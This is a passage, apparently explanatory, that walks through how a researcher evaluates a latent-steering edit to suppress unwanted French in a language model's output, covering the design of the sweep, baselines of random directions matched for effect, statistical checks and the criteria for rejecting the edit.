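Next she runs a small sweep of three latents at four strengths on five kinds of text. With 50 prompts of each kind, that makes 3,000 edited runs. The texts should include ordinary English, French, Italian, mixed languages and arithmetic. She looks for the weakest edit that meets her target, and for sudden changes between one strength and the next.

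She then compares the best edit with 20 random directions, each scaled to change the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount as the French edit on the same texts. Matching the vectors' lengths would be less informative, because a random direction of the same length often barely changes the output and would seem clean for that reason alone.

If the random directions damage arithmetic as much as the French edit does, the size of the change is probably the cause, and she should try a weaker or conditional edit. If the French edit damages Italian more than all 20 random directions do, the problem is probably specific to the latent, since a typical direction would have only about a 5% chance of doing the most damage of the 21. She could then try another latent or make the edit perpendicular to the Italian direction.

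The best of 12 combinations in a sweep will usually look better than it is, so she retests it on new prompts, along with a system prompt that tells the model to answer in English. She needs about 300 prompts of the relevant kind to have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect at least once if it occurs on 1% of them.

She should reject the edit if no strength meets the target within her limits, or if the system prompt meets it with less damage. She should also reject it if random directions of equal effect reduce French just as much, because the latent would have no advantage over them.

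Suppose the winning edit reduces unwanted French to 0.5% and leaves Italian and arithmetic unchanged. But on 400 questions about French passages, 22 answers change from right to wrong and 6 change from wrong to right. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Accuracy on these questions falls by 4 percentage points, twice her limit, so she rejects the edit.
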